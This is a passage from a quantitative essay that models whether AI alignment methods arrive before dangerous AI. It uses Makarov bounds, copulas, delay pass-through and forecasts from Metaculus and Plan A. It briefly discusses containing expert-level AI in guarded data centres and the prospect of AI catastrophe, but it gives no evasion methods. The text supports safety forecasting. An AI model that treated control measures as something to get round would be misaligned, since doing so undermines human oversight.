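In the base example, the difference between the two curves is greatest at 2035.5, halfway between the means. Dangerous AI has a 61.8% chance of arriving by then and alignment has a 38.2% chance, a difference of 23.6 points, so the success probability cannot exceed 76%. The lower limit is zero because alignment is never more likely than dangerous AI to have arrived by a given year. Perfect positive dependence reaches this limit. If alignment were three years ahead instead, the range would run from 24% to 100%.

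These are the *Makarov bounds*. Kolmogorov asked how far the marginals of two quantities restrict the distribution of their sum, and Makarov and Rüschendorf independently answered in 1982. Their answer applies to the race because the gap, C − A, is the sum of C and −A. Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Bounds on the distribution of a sum of two random variables*, corrected several later statements of the bounds. Some earlier authors had confused the probability of "less than" with that of "less than or equal to". The difference matters because the joint distributions that reach the bounds can contain many ties, even when both marginals are continuous.

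Medical statisticians use the bounds because a drug trial also leaves the dependence between two outcomes unknown. The trial shows how patients fare with the drug and how patients fare without it, but no patient is observed both ways. No amount of data from such a trial can determine exactly what share of people the drug helps, so Ruiz and Madrid Padilla (2022) put limits on that share in *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment*. Forecasters of alignment and dangerous AI have less evidence than a trial provides, because they also have to guess the marginals.

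The bounds also show how much the 58.73% in *Safety timelines* depends on assuming independence. With AGI centred on 2040, the marginal distributions alone allow any probability from 12% to 100%.

Information about shared causes narrows the range. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) bounds how often a treatment makes people worse off by computing bounds for each type of patient and then averaging them, which can only tighten the result. A forecaster can similarly compute bounds for each possible length of a shared delay and average them. If the delay leaves each date in the base example with 2.2 years of spread of its own, as it did at a correlation of 0.8, the upper limit falls from 76% to 50%, even if the forecaster knows nothing about how the remaining parts of the two dates are related.

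### A positive correlation that helps the side that is behind

Getting close to 76% in the base example takes an unusual joint distribution. The area under both bell curves is 76% of the area under either one. In 76% of cases, dangerous AI arrives in a year picked at random from this shared area, and alignment arrives a moment earlier. In the other 24%, each date comes independently from the part of its own curve outside the shared area. That part lies entirely after 2035.5 for alignment and entirely before it for dangerous AI, so dangerous AI arrives first.

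Alignment now comes first about 76% of the time, always by a very small margin. In the other 24% of cases, dangerous AI arrives in 2029 on average and alignment in late 2041, nearly 13 years later. The mean gap is still −3 years, because 24% of −12.7 is about −3. Both marginals are still the original bell curves, apart from a negligible shift that puts alignment just ahead when the two dates would otherwise tie. Even if that lead were five weeks, the success probability would still round to 76%.

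The correlation follows from the variance of the gap, which equals 50 × (1 − rho). The squared gap is close to zero in 76% of cases and averages 184 in the rest, for an overall average of 43.4. Subtracting the squared mean gap, 9, leaves a variance of 34.4, so rho is about 0.31.

Alignment arrives later than dangerous AI on average and the correlation is positive, so by the sign rule the success probability should be lower than the 34% for independent dates. The normal model gives 30% at this correlation. The true probability is more than twice that, so alignment is more likely than not to arrive first.

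Ghosh and Nanda (2021), in *Conditional precedence orders for stochastic comparison of random variables*, give a gamble with the same structure. One option pays 999 points for certain. The other pays 1,000 points with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. The risky option wins 60% of the time, but only by one point, and its average payout is 600 points. They conclude that the probability of winning is the right measure only when the margin doesn't matter.

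It does matter in the race, because there is a lag before a method is in place. Even a one-year lag would cut the probability in this example from 76% to zero. For a forecaster who believes in this pattern, the 76% is therefore very sensitive to the lag.

This pattern is extreme, but a milder version is plausible. Suppose AI systems just below the dangerous level usually finish the alignment research, so alignment tends to arrive shortly before dangerous AI. When those systems turn out to be useless for the task, people have to do the work themselves and take another decade or more. These failures would make the average date for alignment late, even though alignment usually came first.

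By shifting percentiles, del Barrio and colleagues construct another joint distribution that reaches the same limit with a correlation of the opposite sign. In the base example, alignment at any percentile up to the 76th is paired with dangerous AI about 24 percentiles higher, and the latest 24% of alignment dates are paired with the earliest 24% of dangerous AI dates. The success probability is again 76%, but the correlation is about −0.1. Both constructions have the same marginals and success probability, so a forecaster can learn very little about either from the correlation.

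### Which copulas keep the order

In the normal model, correlation cannot move the success probability across 50%, and more correlation always moves it further from 50%. These two parts of the rule require different conditions.

De Santis and colleagues found the exact condition for the first part when one date is earlier at every percentile. If both dates had the same marginal distribution, the earlier date would be the one with the lower percentile, so the success probability would depend only on the copula. Making dangerous AI later at every percentile, without changing the copula, turns some failures into successes and no successes into failures. Equal marginals are therefore the worst case for the date that is earlier at every percentile, and a copula guarantees that date at least a 50% chance of coming first only if it does so when the marginals are equal.

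A copula is *symmetric* if swapping the two percentiles leaves it unchanged. With a symmetric copula, equal marginals and no ties, each date has a 50% chance of coming first. The Gaussian copula is symmetric, and so are all *Archimedean* copulas, a class that *Usual stochastic orderings of the second-order statistics* (2024) describes as including the Clayton, Gumbel and Frank families. An Archimedean copula transforms each percentile with the same function, adds the results and transforms the sum back, so the order of the percentiles doesn't matter.

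For Archimedean copulas, the guarantee also covers the size of the lead. Belzunce and Martínez-Riquelme (2026), in *A new stochastic dominance criterion for dependent random variables with applications*, proved that under these copulas, if one quantity is smaller at every percentile, it is at least as likely to be smaller by any given amount or more as to be larger by that amount or more. So if alignment's date is earlier at every percentile, alignment is at least as likely to arrive five or more years before dangerous AI as five or more years after it. They also show that in the bivariate normal model, the date with the earlier mean has this advantage whatever the correlation and the spreads.

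Asymmetric copulas can break the guarantee. Suppose both dates follow the same bell curve, with a spread of five years, and each percentile of alignment's date is paired with the percentile of dangerous AI's date ten points lower. The earliest tenth of alignment's dates have no percentile ten points below them, so they are paired with the latest tenth of dangerous AI's dates. Alignment comes first only in those cases, which gives it a 10% probability. Moving alignment's whole distribution one day earlier makes every percentile of its date earlier than the same percentile for dangerous AI, but the probability stays at 10%. De Santis and colleagues use the same construction to show that the probability can take any value when the marginals are equal.

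Symmetry does not guarantee the second part of the rule, that positive correlation lowers the chance of the side that is behind. Suppose that in the base example the gap is either just above zero or six years below it, with equal probability. The mean gap is −3 years and its spread is 3 years, so its variance is 9 and the correlation is 0.82. A symmetric copula can produce this while barely changing the two bell curves. Alignment then comes first in nearly 50% of cases, compared with 34% under independence and 16% in a normal model with the same correlation. The strong positive correlation has helped the side that is behind, although its chance stays below 50%, as symmetry requires.

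The race may well be asymmetric, because the arrival of dangerous AI could change how fast alignment research goes. Engineers use *load-sharing* models for pairs of parts in which the failure of one puts more strain on the other. De Santis and colleagues describe a model in which one part has a constant failure rate until the other fails and a higher rate afterwards. Suppose alignment behaves like that part, arriving at a rate of 0.05 a year until dangerous AI appears, and dangerous AI arrives at a rate of 0.10 a year. Once a dangerous system exists, researchers can study it and governments pay attention, so alignment's rate rises to 0.50 a year, assuming the system has not yet caused a catastrophe that ends the work.

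Alignment still comes first only one third of the time, because the jump happens only after dangerous AI has arrived. The two marginals look more encouraging, with an average wait of 8 years for alignment and 10 years for dangerous AI, and medians of 6.1 and 6.9 years. A forecaster who combined these marginals through any of the usual symmetric copulas would miss that the arrival of dangerous AI causes most of alignment's early dates, which follow shortly after it. The forecaster could avoid this mistake by asking for the rate at which alignment arrives while dangerous AI has not. That rate is 0.05 a year, half the rate for dangerous AI.

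## What happens to the chance of success if dangerous AI comes early or is delayed?

Suppose that, in the base example with a correlation of 0.8, dangerous AI arrives in 2039, five years later than its mean date. If the technology was not ready until 2039, the probability that alignment comes first is 25%. If the technology would have been ready in 2034 but a treaty held it back for five years without slowing alignment research, the probability is 75%. When the technology itself is late, alignment will probably be late too, but a delay imposed by governments is not evidence that alignment will be late. The effect of learning the capability date therefore has to be calculated separately from the effect of changing it.

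### Learning the date

As before, x and y are the numbers of years by which alignment and dangerous AI arrive later than their mean dates. Split x into a part that y predicts and a remainder, e, that has no correlation with y:

x = b × y + e

Because e adds nothing to the covariance of x and y, that covariance is b times the variance of C. It also equals rho × sd(A) × sd(C), so dividing by the variance of C gives

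b = rho × sd(A) ÷ sd(C)

The slope b is the number of years the expected alignment date moves for each year that the capability date turns out later or earlier than expected. The variance of e is var(A) − b² × var(C), which equals var(A) × (1 − rho²). In a bivariate normal distribution e is independent of y, so the remaining uncertainty about the alignment date is the same whatever the capability date turns out to be.

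The gap differs from its mean by y − x, or (1 − b) × y − e. For a known capability date, only e is still uncertain, and the normal formula becomes

success probability given C = Phi((mean gap + (1 − b) × y) ÷ (sd(A) × √(1 − rho²)))

If b is below 1, an early date for dangerous AI lowers the chance of success, because alignment's expected date moves earlier by a smaller amount. If b is exactly 1, both dates move equally and the chance stays the same. If b is above 1, alignment's expected date moves more and the chance rises. The table keeps the base example's means and a five-year spread for dangerous AI.

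| Spread of A, correlation | b | Success if C is 2029 | Success if C is 2034 | Success if C is 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years, 0 | 0 | 5% | 27% | 66% |
| 5 years, 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 24% | 45% |
| 5 years, 0.8 | 0.8 | 9% | 16% | 25% |
| 10 years, 0.5 | 1 | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 10 years, 0.8 | 1.6 | 50% | 31% | 16% |

When the spreads are equal, b equals the correlation and cannot exceed 1, so early dangerous AI never raises the chance of success. It can do so only if the alignment date is the more uncertain of the two. In the bottom row, dangerous AI arriving five years early implies that alignment will be about eight years early. Both dates are then centred on 2029, so alignment has an even chance of arriving first.

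The top and bottom rows have almost the same overall success probability, 34% and 33%. But if two forecasters with these views heard that dangerous AI will exist in 2029, one would lower their estimate to 5% and the other would raise theirs to 50%. Asking people only for an overall probability would not reveal this disagreement.

It takes a strong link to push b above 1. In the earlier model that adds a shared delay with a 10-year spread to the base example, b is 100 ÷ 125, or 0.8. The shared delay cancels out of the gap between the two dates, but an early capability date is still mildly bad news because some of the earliness probably comes from luck specific to dangerous AI. For b to exceed 1, each year of shared delay would have to push the alignment date back by more than 1.25 years.

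The same threshold applies to lognormal waits, with log spreads in place of spreads. In the earlier example, with median waits of 8 years for alignment and 10 for dangerous AI, alignment's log spread is twice as large. There b is twice the correlation of the logarithms, so if that correlation is above 0.5, alignment is more likely to come first when dangerous AI comes early. At a correlation of 0.8, alignment comes first with a probability of 86% if dangerous AI takes 5 years, 65% if it takes 10 and 37% if it takes 20. This would surprise most people who worry about short timelines. It follows from assuming that the alignment date is much harder to predict than the date of dangerous AI, and that whatever speeds up AI progress also speeds up alignment progress.

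### What risk estimates by arrival date imply

Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022) collects forecasts on a related question, the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster if AGI arrives in different periods. In late 2025, the estimates were 50% for arrival in 2025–29, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040–59 and 15% for 2060–99.

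If we use risk as a proxy for the chance of losing the race, the probabilities of success are 50%, 72%, 84% and 85%. They rise as the arrival date gets later, so b is below 1, and learning that dangerous AI will arrive early lowers the estimated chance of success.

The size of b is much less certain. In the normal model, a rise from 50% to 72% corresponds to 0.58 standard deviations, and the midpoints of the first two periods are 7.5 years apart. This makes b about 0.6 if the alignment date has a standard deviation of five years once the capability date is known, and about 0.2 if that standard deviation is 10 years. Neither value fits the later periods, because the probability of success barely rises after 2040. One explanation is that more time does not reduce some of the risk, as in the earlier assumption that alignment has a fixed chance of never arriving.

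Existential risk is only a proxy for the chance of losing this race. AGI might arrive before or after AI that could cause a catastrophe. People might also survive a lost race, or win the race and then use well-aligned systems to do something terrible. Suppose catastrophe follows 60% of lost races and 5% of won ones. A 50% existential risk then corresponds to an 18% chance of winning, and a 28% risk to a 58% chance, a much steeper rise than before. If later races are also easier to survive, risk would fall with time even if b were 1.

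Another problem with reading b from these figures is that they can mix the effect of learning the date with the effect of changing it. AGI might arrive in the 2040s because it was hard to build, or because governments slowed it down to make it safe. A forecaster who expects slowdowns to work would give late arrivals a lower risk for that reason. The question is also due to resolve in January 2125, so no forecaster can expect to be scored on it. It seems reasonable to take the sign of 1 − b from the estimates, but not much more.

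### Changing the date

In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Neither AI research nor alignment research proves difficult in this scenario, but someone who knew only the final date might conclude that AI research had been difficult and that alignment research probably had been too.

In the shared-cause model, a treaty that adds a year to the capability date changes neither the shared delay nor the part of the alignment date specific to alignment, so it adds a full year to the gap between the two dates at any correlation. The next table compares dangerous AI that was not ready until 2039 with dangerous AI that would have been ready in 2034 without a treaty.

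| Spread of A, correlation | Success, ready in 2039 | Success, ready in 2034 but held until 2039 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years, 0 | 66% | 66% |
| 5 years, 0.5 | 45% | 68% |
| 5 years, 0.8 | 25% | 75% |
| 10 years, 0.8 | 16% | 63% |

Learning that dangerous AI will come late and delaying it give the same chance of success only if the two dates are independent. In the bottom row, learning that it will come late lowers the chance of success, but delaying it more than doubles the chance from the 31% for an undelayed arrival in 2034.

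The correlation doesn't determine which column applies, because different causes can produce the same joint distribution. Suppose there is no shared cause and alignment research depends on having advanced models to study. Each year's change in the capability date moves the alignment date by 0.8 years, and alignment has a further independent spread of three years. The dates then have the same means and spreads as in the base example and a correlation of 0.8, as they could with a shared cause. But a treaty that delays dangerous AI by five years also delays alignment by four, so alignment gains only one year on dangerous AI. The treaty raises the overall success probability from 17% to 26%, compared with 74% under the shared cause. Even data from thousands of past races would not distinguish the two models if it included only the pairs of dates.

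Progress on alignment can also affect when dangerous AI arrives. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a game between two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold, the level of capability that existing safety work can handle, rises steadily. Any capability above the threshold exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits. When that danger is high enough, two evenly matched firms can have an incentive to race up to the threshold and then advance only as fast as it rises. Slow safety research then slows capability progress, so the two dates would be very strongly correlated, and dangerous AI would come no sooner than the means to make it safe. At intermediate levels of danger, however, racing past the threshold is also an equilibrium, so the firms may not hold back. If they do, a breakthrough that brings alignment forward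 by a year also brings dangerous AI forward, and so adds little to the gap between them.

Alignment researchers have argued over the same distinction. The forum post *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)* quotes the researcher John Wentworth, who wrote that timelines are "correlated with takeoff speeds, but not really causally upstream". Takeoff speed is how quickly AI would keep improving once it could speed up its own development. Wentworth thought people should ask directly about the hidden factors behind both timelines and takeoff speed, such as what kind of AI design will take off first.

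The post largely accepts this and describes one such factor. Most AI research follows a few mainstream designs, but a small group working on a different one, perhaps modeled on how the brain learns, might stumble on a system that improves itself within weeks. Dangerous AI would then arrive early, and existing alignment methods might not suit it. If it instead came early from scaling up today's language models, the chance of success would be higher, because researchers have already spent years studying those models. A forecaster who knew the design as well as the date would need b much less.

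### When a delay also slows alignment

Most real delays probably lie between the extremes. Let p be the *pass-through*, the share of a delay in the capability date that carries over to the alignment date. A delay of D years then adds (1 − p) × D years to the gap, and

success probability after the delay = Phi((mean gap + (1 − p) × D) ÷ spread of the gap)

At a pass-through of 0, the delay does not slow alignment research. At 1, alignment research loses as much time as capability research, so the delay does not improve the chance of success. The pass-through can exceed 1 if a badly designed rule slows alignment more than it slows dangerous AI, or fall below 0 if a rule speeds alignment up. The next table shows the effect of a five-year delay in the base example.

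| Pass-through | Years added to the gap | Success, correlation 0 | Success, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 7.5 | 74% | 92% |
| 0 | 5 | 61% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 47% | 44% |
| 1 | 0 | 34% | 17% |
| 1.5 | −2.5 | 22% | 4% |

Fudenberg and Koh's model has zero pass-through, because their safety threshold rises at a fixed rate whatever the firms do. If the threshold rises at half the firms' top speed, and the leading system is one year of full-speed progress above it, a two-year pause gives the threshold time to catch up. The fixed rate is convenient for studying competition, but it leaves out any help that better AI gives to safety research.

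That help may be large. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development to give safety research time to catch up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that Amodei also thinks safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than with earlier ones. If so, a pause a few years ago would have had a high pass-through, because researchers would have spent it working with weaker tools. A pause now could have a much lower pass-through.

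In Gan's own model, two one-year pauses with the same effect on the capability date can have very different effects on the alignment date, depending on how the lab reallocates its computing power. A lab at full speed puts half its computing into capability research and 5% into safety, and uses the rest to serve customers. If the lab moves all its computing to customers during the pause, safety research stops along with capability research, so pass-through is close to 1. If it instead moves the computing freed from capability research to safety, safety's share rises from 5% to 55%. Alignment would then arrive sooner than it would have without the pause, so pass-through is negative.

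Delay has another advantage in this model because computing power quadruples every year while the lab waits. A lab that starts a year late can follow the full-speed path at the same pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and can use much of the difference for safety.

When the delay comes also matters. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race gives researchers less time to work on systems at any given level of capability, and draws people and AI labour away from safety. Slower progress would restore some of that time and labour. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of *AI 2040*, warns that the time may be wasted if it comes too early. If the world had slowed down before the invention of the transformer, the design behind current language models, researchers would have had to throw out most of what they learned.

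In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once AGI exists. Researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with their research, instead of working on its predecessors and guessing which methods will carry over. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then a long slowdown. For many of the settings he tries, the best policy is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before using it widely.

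Bostrom's pause may begin after C, if the first AGI is already capable of causing a catastrophe. The pause would then give people time to try to keep the system contained, but it would not change the order of the two dates. A pause just below the dangerous level would gain some of the windfall and still delay C. In the earlier example, testing takes five years and needs systems that appear only three years before dangerous AI. A delay before those systems appear moves both dates by the same amount, so pass-through is 1 and the testing still finishes two years late. Holding capability just below the dangerous level for more than two years delays only C, so pass-through is zero and the testing finishes before dangerous AI arrives.

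*AI 2040* proposes something similar. As *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises it, the United States and China would let AI advance to about the level of the best human experts by the mid-2030s, then hold it there for around ten years. During that time, they would keep the AI systems in guarded data centres and use them for alignment research. The plan depends on these systems being useful enough to speed up the research and weak enough to contain.

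### How much of a planned delay survives

The plan's supporters do not want the longest possible pause, partly because the agreement behind it might not last. *Introducing Plan A* compares it to arms control. The treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted for decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Either side might also be secretly training an AI on a small stock of hidden chips, and better chips and algorithms would eventually let far more groups build dangerous systems.

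According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of the planners estimates a roughly 50% chance that such a deal breaks down or seriously weakens within ten years. If the risk is the same every year and a breakdown ends the delay at once, a planned ten-year delay lasts 7.2 years on average. In the base example, with a correlation of 0.8 and zero pass-through, alignment has a 99% chance of coming first after a full ten-year delay. Allowing for breakdowns reduces this to 80%.

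If a pause breaks down, the remaining progress toward dangerous AI may go faster than it would have without the pause. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that in *AI 2040*, software progress pauses while computing power keeps growing, by about 100 times between 2030 and 2033 and another 100 times by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion, a rapid burst of AI-driven improvement, about five times faster. A collapse in 2033 would therefore make it about 25 times faster. If dangerous AI was one year away when a three-year pause began, the remaining year of progress would take about two weeks, so the pause would delay dangerous AI by roughly two years. Alignment researchers would also lose most of the year they would have had with systems close to the dangerous level. If they were counting on that year,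 the useful delay would be even shorter. Forethought suggests limiting the growth of computing power instead and letting software advance slowly, though it is unsure which approach is safer.

### What an extra year of lead is worth

The value of a small increase in the gap is the slope of the success probability as the mean gap rises. Differentiating Phi(m/s) with respect to m, where m is the mean gap and s its spread, gives

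value of extra lead = phi(m/s) ÷ s

A small delay to dangerous AI raises the chance of success by about the length of the delay times the height, at zero, of the bell curve for the gap between the two dates. The delay changes the outcome only in cases where alignment would have arrived just after dangerous AI, and the height of the curve at zero measures how common those cases are.

In the base example the rate is about 5 percentage points a year for independent dates, 7 at a correlation of 0.5, 8 at 0.8 and 4 at 0.95. Raising the correlation makes the bell curve narrower and taller, which increases the number of close races as long as zero stays near the middle. But it also leaves zero further out in the tail. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero shows that the two effects balance when

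s = |m|

Extra lead is therefore most valuable when the spread of the gap equals the size of the expected gap. In the base example, this means a spread of three years, which requires a correlation of 0.82. Extra lead then raises the chance of success at a rate of 8.1 percentage points a year.

These rates apply at the start of a delay. When alignment is expected to arrive after dangerous AI, each further year of delay raises the chance of success by more than the year before, until the two expected dates are the same. This effect is stronger at high correlations.

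| Correlation | Rate at the start, points per year | First full year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.95 | 4 | 7 | 16 | 24 |

After three years of delay, alignment and dangerous AI are equally likely to come first at every correlation in the table. At a correlation of 0.95, half of the total improvement comes in the third year, so a government that judged the policy by its first few months would think it nearly useless. At a correlation of 1, the first three years would achieve nothing and any further delay would guarantee success. When alignment is already ahead, the pattern reverses and each extra year is worth less than the one before. Pass-through reduces the lead that each year of delay gives alignment. At a correlation of 0.8 and a pass-through of one half, a year of delay initially adds 4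 percentage points to the chance of success instead of 8.

Bostrom finds a similar peak with a different model, in which he weighs the benefit of safer AI against the deaths from ordinary causes while the world waits for AI's medical benefits. The best wait is longest when safety research moves at an intermediate speed. It is short when research is very fast, because the risk soon falls, and usually short when research is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk so little. Gan makes the related point that extra time helps only if research turns it into protection, and nobody has measured how well it does. In his numerical scenario, development may last at most 30 months, and meeting a strict limit on danger takes at least 17.2 months with all computing devoted to safety. If safety research is half as productive as he assumes, the same work takes 34 months and a permitted delay of one year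 is too short. In the race, less productive research means a later alignment date, which makes m more negative and the first extra year less valuable.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a much lower estimate of one percentage point a year. It guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that alignment research would take about 50 years to remove that risk. An evenly matched race gives the same rate only if the gap has a spread of 40 years, nearly six times the spread in the base example with independent dates. The paper's estimate is therefore lower mainly because it allows for far more uncertainty about how long alignment will take. Even one point a year is far more than the risk the paper estimates from waiting, with dangers such as nuclear war and asteroids adding about 0.003 points a year.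 It considers engineered pandemics and other new technologies a more serious reason not to wait too long.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives more recent guesses: a 20% chance of a great future with no slowdown, 50% with a crude ten-year slowdown that cannot tell safety research from capability research, and 95% with a well-run ten-year slowdown. If we roughly translate these into success probabilities in a normal model, and assume that the well-run slowdown adds all ten years to the gap, the mean gap without a slowdown is −3.4 years and its spread is 4.0 years. The crude slowdown adds only 3.4 years to the gap, so the pass-through, the share of the delay that also delays alignment, is about two thirds. Three guesses will always fit a model with three adjustable numbers, so the fit doesn't test the model. But in this model, the author's preference for a good slowdown over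 a long one amounts to a belief about pass-through. On these figures, four well-run years would add more to the gap than ten crude ones.

An extra year of lead can also add a risk that comparing the two dates misses. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that slower development means reaching each level of capability with more safety knowledge but spending more months there. If the systems in use during a pause carry a 1% risk of catastrophe each month, a year of waiting adds about 11 percentage points of risk. That is more than the 9 points that the first extra year adds to the chance that alignment arrives first, at a correlation of 0.8. The comparison applies only if those systems are already somewhat dangerous. A pause that starts well below the dangerous level avoids most of this risk but is also the kind most likely to delay alignment research.

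## How can the correlation be estimated, and what do forecasts suggest?

Every result so far, including the value of an extra year of lead, depends on the correlation between the two dates. Data cannot settle that correlation, so it has to be estimated by judgement. A forecaster can ask people for it directly, infer it from forecasts of whether alignment will arrive before dangerous AI, or estimate it from arguments about how AI research works.

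### What a thousand races would not show

The race happens once, so it will yield at most one pair of dates. Suppose that in the base example both dates turn out five years later than expected, which is one full spread. That outcome is only 2.6 times as likely at a correlation of 0.8 as it is if the dates are independent, so it would be weak evidence of correlation, and it would come too late to be useful.

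Observing more races between alignment and dangerous AI would help estimate the correlation if people could record both arrival dates each time. Often they could not, because if dangerous AI came first and caused a catastrophe, nobody would learn when alignment would have arrived. The record would show only which came first and when. The statistician Anastasios Tsiatis proved in 1975 that one cannot determine from such records how dependent two waiting times are, because for any dependent pair, some independent pair would produce exactly the same records.

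For example, suppose that in the earlier model with exponential waits, alignment takes 20 years on average and dangerous AI takes 10, and a Gumbel survival copula (a formula that makes early arrivals cluster) links them with a Kendall's tau of 0.5. Alignment then arrives first 20% of the time, and the first arrival comes after 8.9 years on average. Two independent exponential waits with averages of about 45 and 11 years give the same results. The two cases match in every other feature of a record that shows only which arrived first and when, so even a thousand such records could not distinguish them.

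The matching independent pair is defined by the rates at which alignment and dangerous AI arrive at each moment, among the races in which neither has arrived yet. Two independent waits with those rates reproduce the record. Their averages can be quite different from those of the real waits, as the 45 years for alignment shows, so even the average wait for alignment could not be worked out from the record.

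Knowing one of the marginals would resolve the ambiguity in this example. If the historian knew that alignment takes 20 years on average and that both waits are exponential, a 20% share of wins could not come from independent dates. A forecaster is in a slightly better position than the historian, being able to state beliefs about both marginals as well as about the winner.

### Asking for a conditional chance

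Few people have a number in mind for the correlation between two dates, so it helps to ask an easier question. If you learned that dangerous AI will arrive later than your median date for it, what probability would you give that alignment also arrives later than your median date for alignment? This probability, q, should be 50% for someone who considers the dates independent and 100% for someone who thinks they always fall at the same percentile.

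In the normal model, q determines rho. Let x and y again be the lateness of alignment and of dangerous AI, but measured in spreads instead of years. Then

x = rho × y + √(1 − rho²) × w

where w is a standard normal draw independent of y. Plot y and w as a point on a plane. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre, because two independent standard bell curves have no preferred direction. Dangerous AI is late when y is positive, which covers half of the directions. Alignment is late when x is positive, which covers another half, turned from the first by an angle whose cosine is rho. The two halves overlap by 180° minus that angle. At a correlation of 0.5 the angle is 60°, so they share 120° of the 180° in which dangerous AI is late, and q is two thirds. In general,

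rho = sin(π × (q − 1/2))

| Answer to the question (q) | Correlation | Success in the base example |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 34% |
| 60% | 0.31 | 30% |
| 67% | 0.50 | 27% |
| 70% | 0.59 | 25% |
| 80% | 0.81 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 3% |

People tend to answer such questions in round numbers. Rounding matters little at the top of the table, where going from 50% to 60% lowers the probability of success by four points, but going from 80% to 90% lowers it by fourteen. Anyone who answers 90% should probably check that answer before using it by asking what could make one date early and the other late.

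The question uses only whether each date falls before or after its median, so it works unchanged for lognormal waits, where it gives the correlation of the logarithms that the success formula needs. Each date is early exactly half the time, so if alignment is late in 70% of the cases where dangerous AI is late, it must be early in 70% of the cases where dangerous AI is early, whatever the joint distribution. A person who gives 70% to one version and 55% to the other has therefore answered inconsistently. Someone who thinks that early dates are more closely linked than late ones has to express this through more extreme percentiles, such as the earliest tenth, and needs a copula other than the Gaussian one.

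The question also has to be worded in terms of *learning* that dangerous AI will be late, because people who picture a treaty delaying it may answer 50% even though they believe the two dates have a strong shared cause.

A second question can check the answer to the first: what is the median alignment date if dangerous AI arrives in 2029, and what is it if dangerous AI arrives in 2039? Someone who answers 2034 and 2040 moves the alignment date by six years for a ten-year change in the arrival of dangerous AI, so the slope b is 0.6. If the two dates have equal spreads, the correlation is also 0.6, and that person's answer to the first question should be about 70%.

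In experiments published in 2000, Robert Clemen, Gregory Fischer and Robert Winkler compared six ways of asking people to judge dependence. Asking directly for a correlation gave the most accurate answers, which slightly weakens the case made above for asking an easier question. Averaging the results of several methods also improved accuracy. The researchers could check the answers against real data. Nobody can do that for the dates of alignment and dangerous AI, so it seems wise to ask in more than one way and to distrust an estimate that depends on the wording.

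The correlation can also be estimated from how a forecaster revises both dates in response to news, even though there is only one race. Suppose that three pieces of news move the date for dangerous AI by −2, +1 and −1 years, and the date for alignment by −1, +1 and 0. The products of the paired revisions add up to 3. Dividing that by the sum of the squared revisions for dangerous AI, which is 6, gives a slope of 0.5. For a consistent forecaster, the products of all the revisions until both dates are known add up, on average, to the covariance of the dates. Three revisions are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the method assumes that future news will resemble past news. But a few years of quarterly forecasts for both dates would be better evidence of a forecaster's implied correlation than any single answer. The AI Futures Project already revises its capability forecasts roughly quarterly,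 but no comparable public series for alignment seems to exist.

### Working back from a forecast of the race

Sometimes people forecast the race itself. If p is their success probability, m their mean gap, and z the point at which Phi(z) equals p, the spread of the gap has to be m ÷ z. The formula for the variance of the gap then gives

rho = (var(A) + var(C) − (m ÷ z)²) ÷ (2 × sd(A) × sd(C))

In the base example, a direct forecast of 10% corresponds to a z of −1.28. The spread of the gap is then 3 ÷ 1.28, or 2.3 years, which gives a rho of 0.89. No correlation can produce a probability above 38%, the value at a rho of −1, so a forecaster who gave a higher number would have to change the forecast for one of the dates.

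The trouble is that a low forecast has another explanation. The person may simply expect alignment later than 2037.

| Direct forecast of success | Correlation, if alignment's mean date is 2037 | Alignment's mean date, if the dates are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.35 | 2038 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 2040 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 2043 |
| 1% | 0.97 | 2050 |

Mixtures of the two explanations fit equally well. For instance, moving the mean date for alignment by three years, to 2040, lowers the correlation implied by a 10% forecast from an extreme 0.89 to a moderate 0.56. Three years is small compared with the usual disagreements about when alignment will arrive.

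The best-known direct forecasts have this problem. According to Metaculus' April 2022 essay *AI safety and timelines*, forecasters on the platform gave a 10% chance that people would consider the control problem solved before the first AGI. The control problem is broader than alignment, since it includes ways of restricting what an AI can do. The same forecasters gave a median date of 2037 for AGI, with more than a quarter of the probability before 2030, which implies a spread of at least ten years.

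The platform had no matching date for alignment. If both dates had a spread of ten years, the 10% would be consistent with an alignment date centred on 2055 under independence, 2050 at a correlation of 0.5, or 2045 at a correlation of 0.8. It would not be consistent with the alignment date of 2037 that *Safety timelines* used later that year, because the two dates would then have had the same mean and the chance would have been 50% at every correlation below 1.

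In September 2024, the platform's forecasters gave a 1% chance that anyone would solve the control problem before "weak" AGI, which they expected in April 2028. Both numbers appear alongside a related question, Haifisch's *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence?* Weak AGI is an easier milestone and should arrive sooner, so the drop from 10% to 1% doesn't show that forecasters became more pessimistic.

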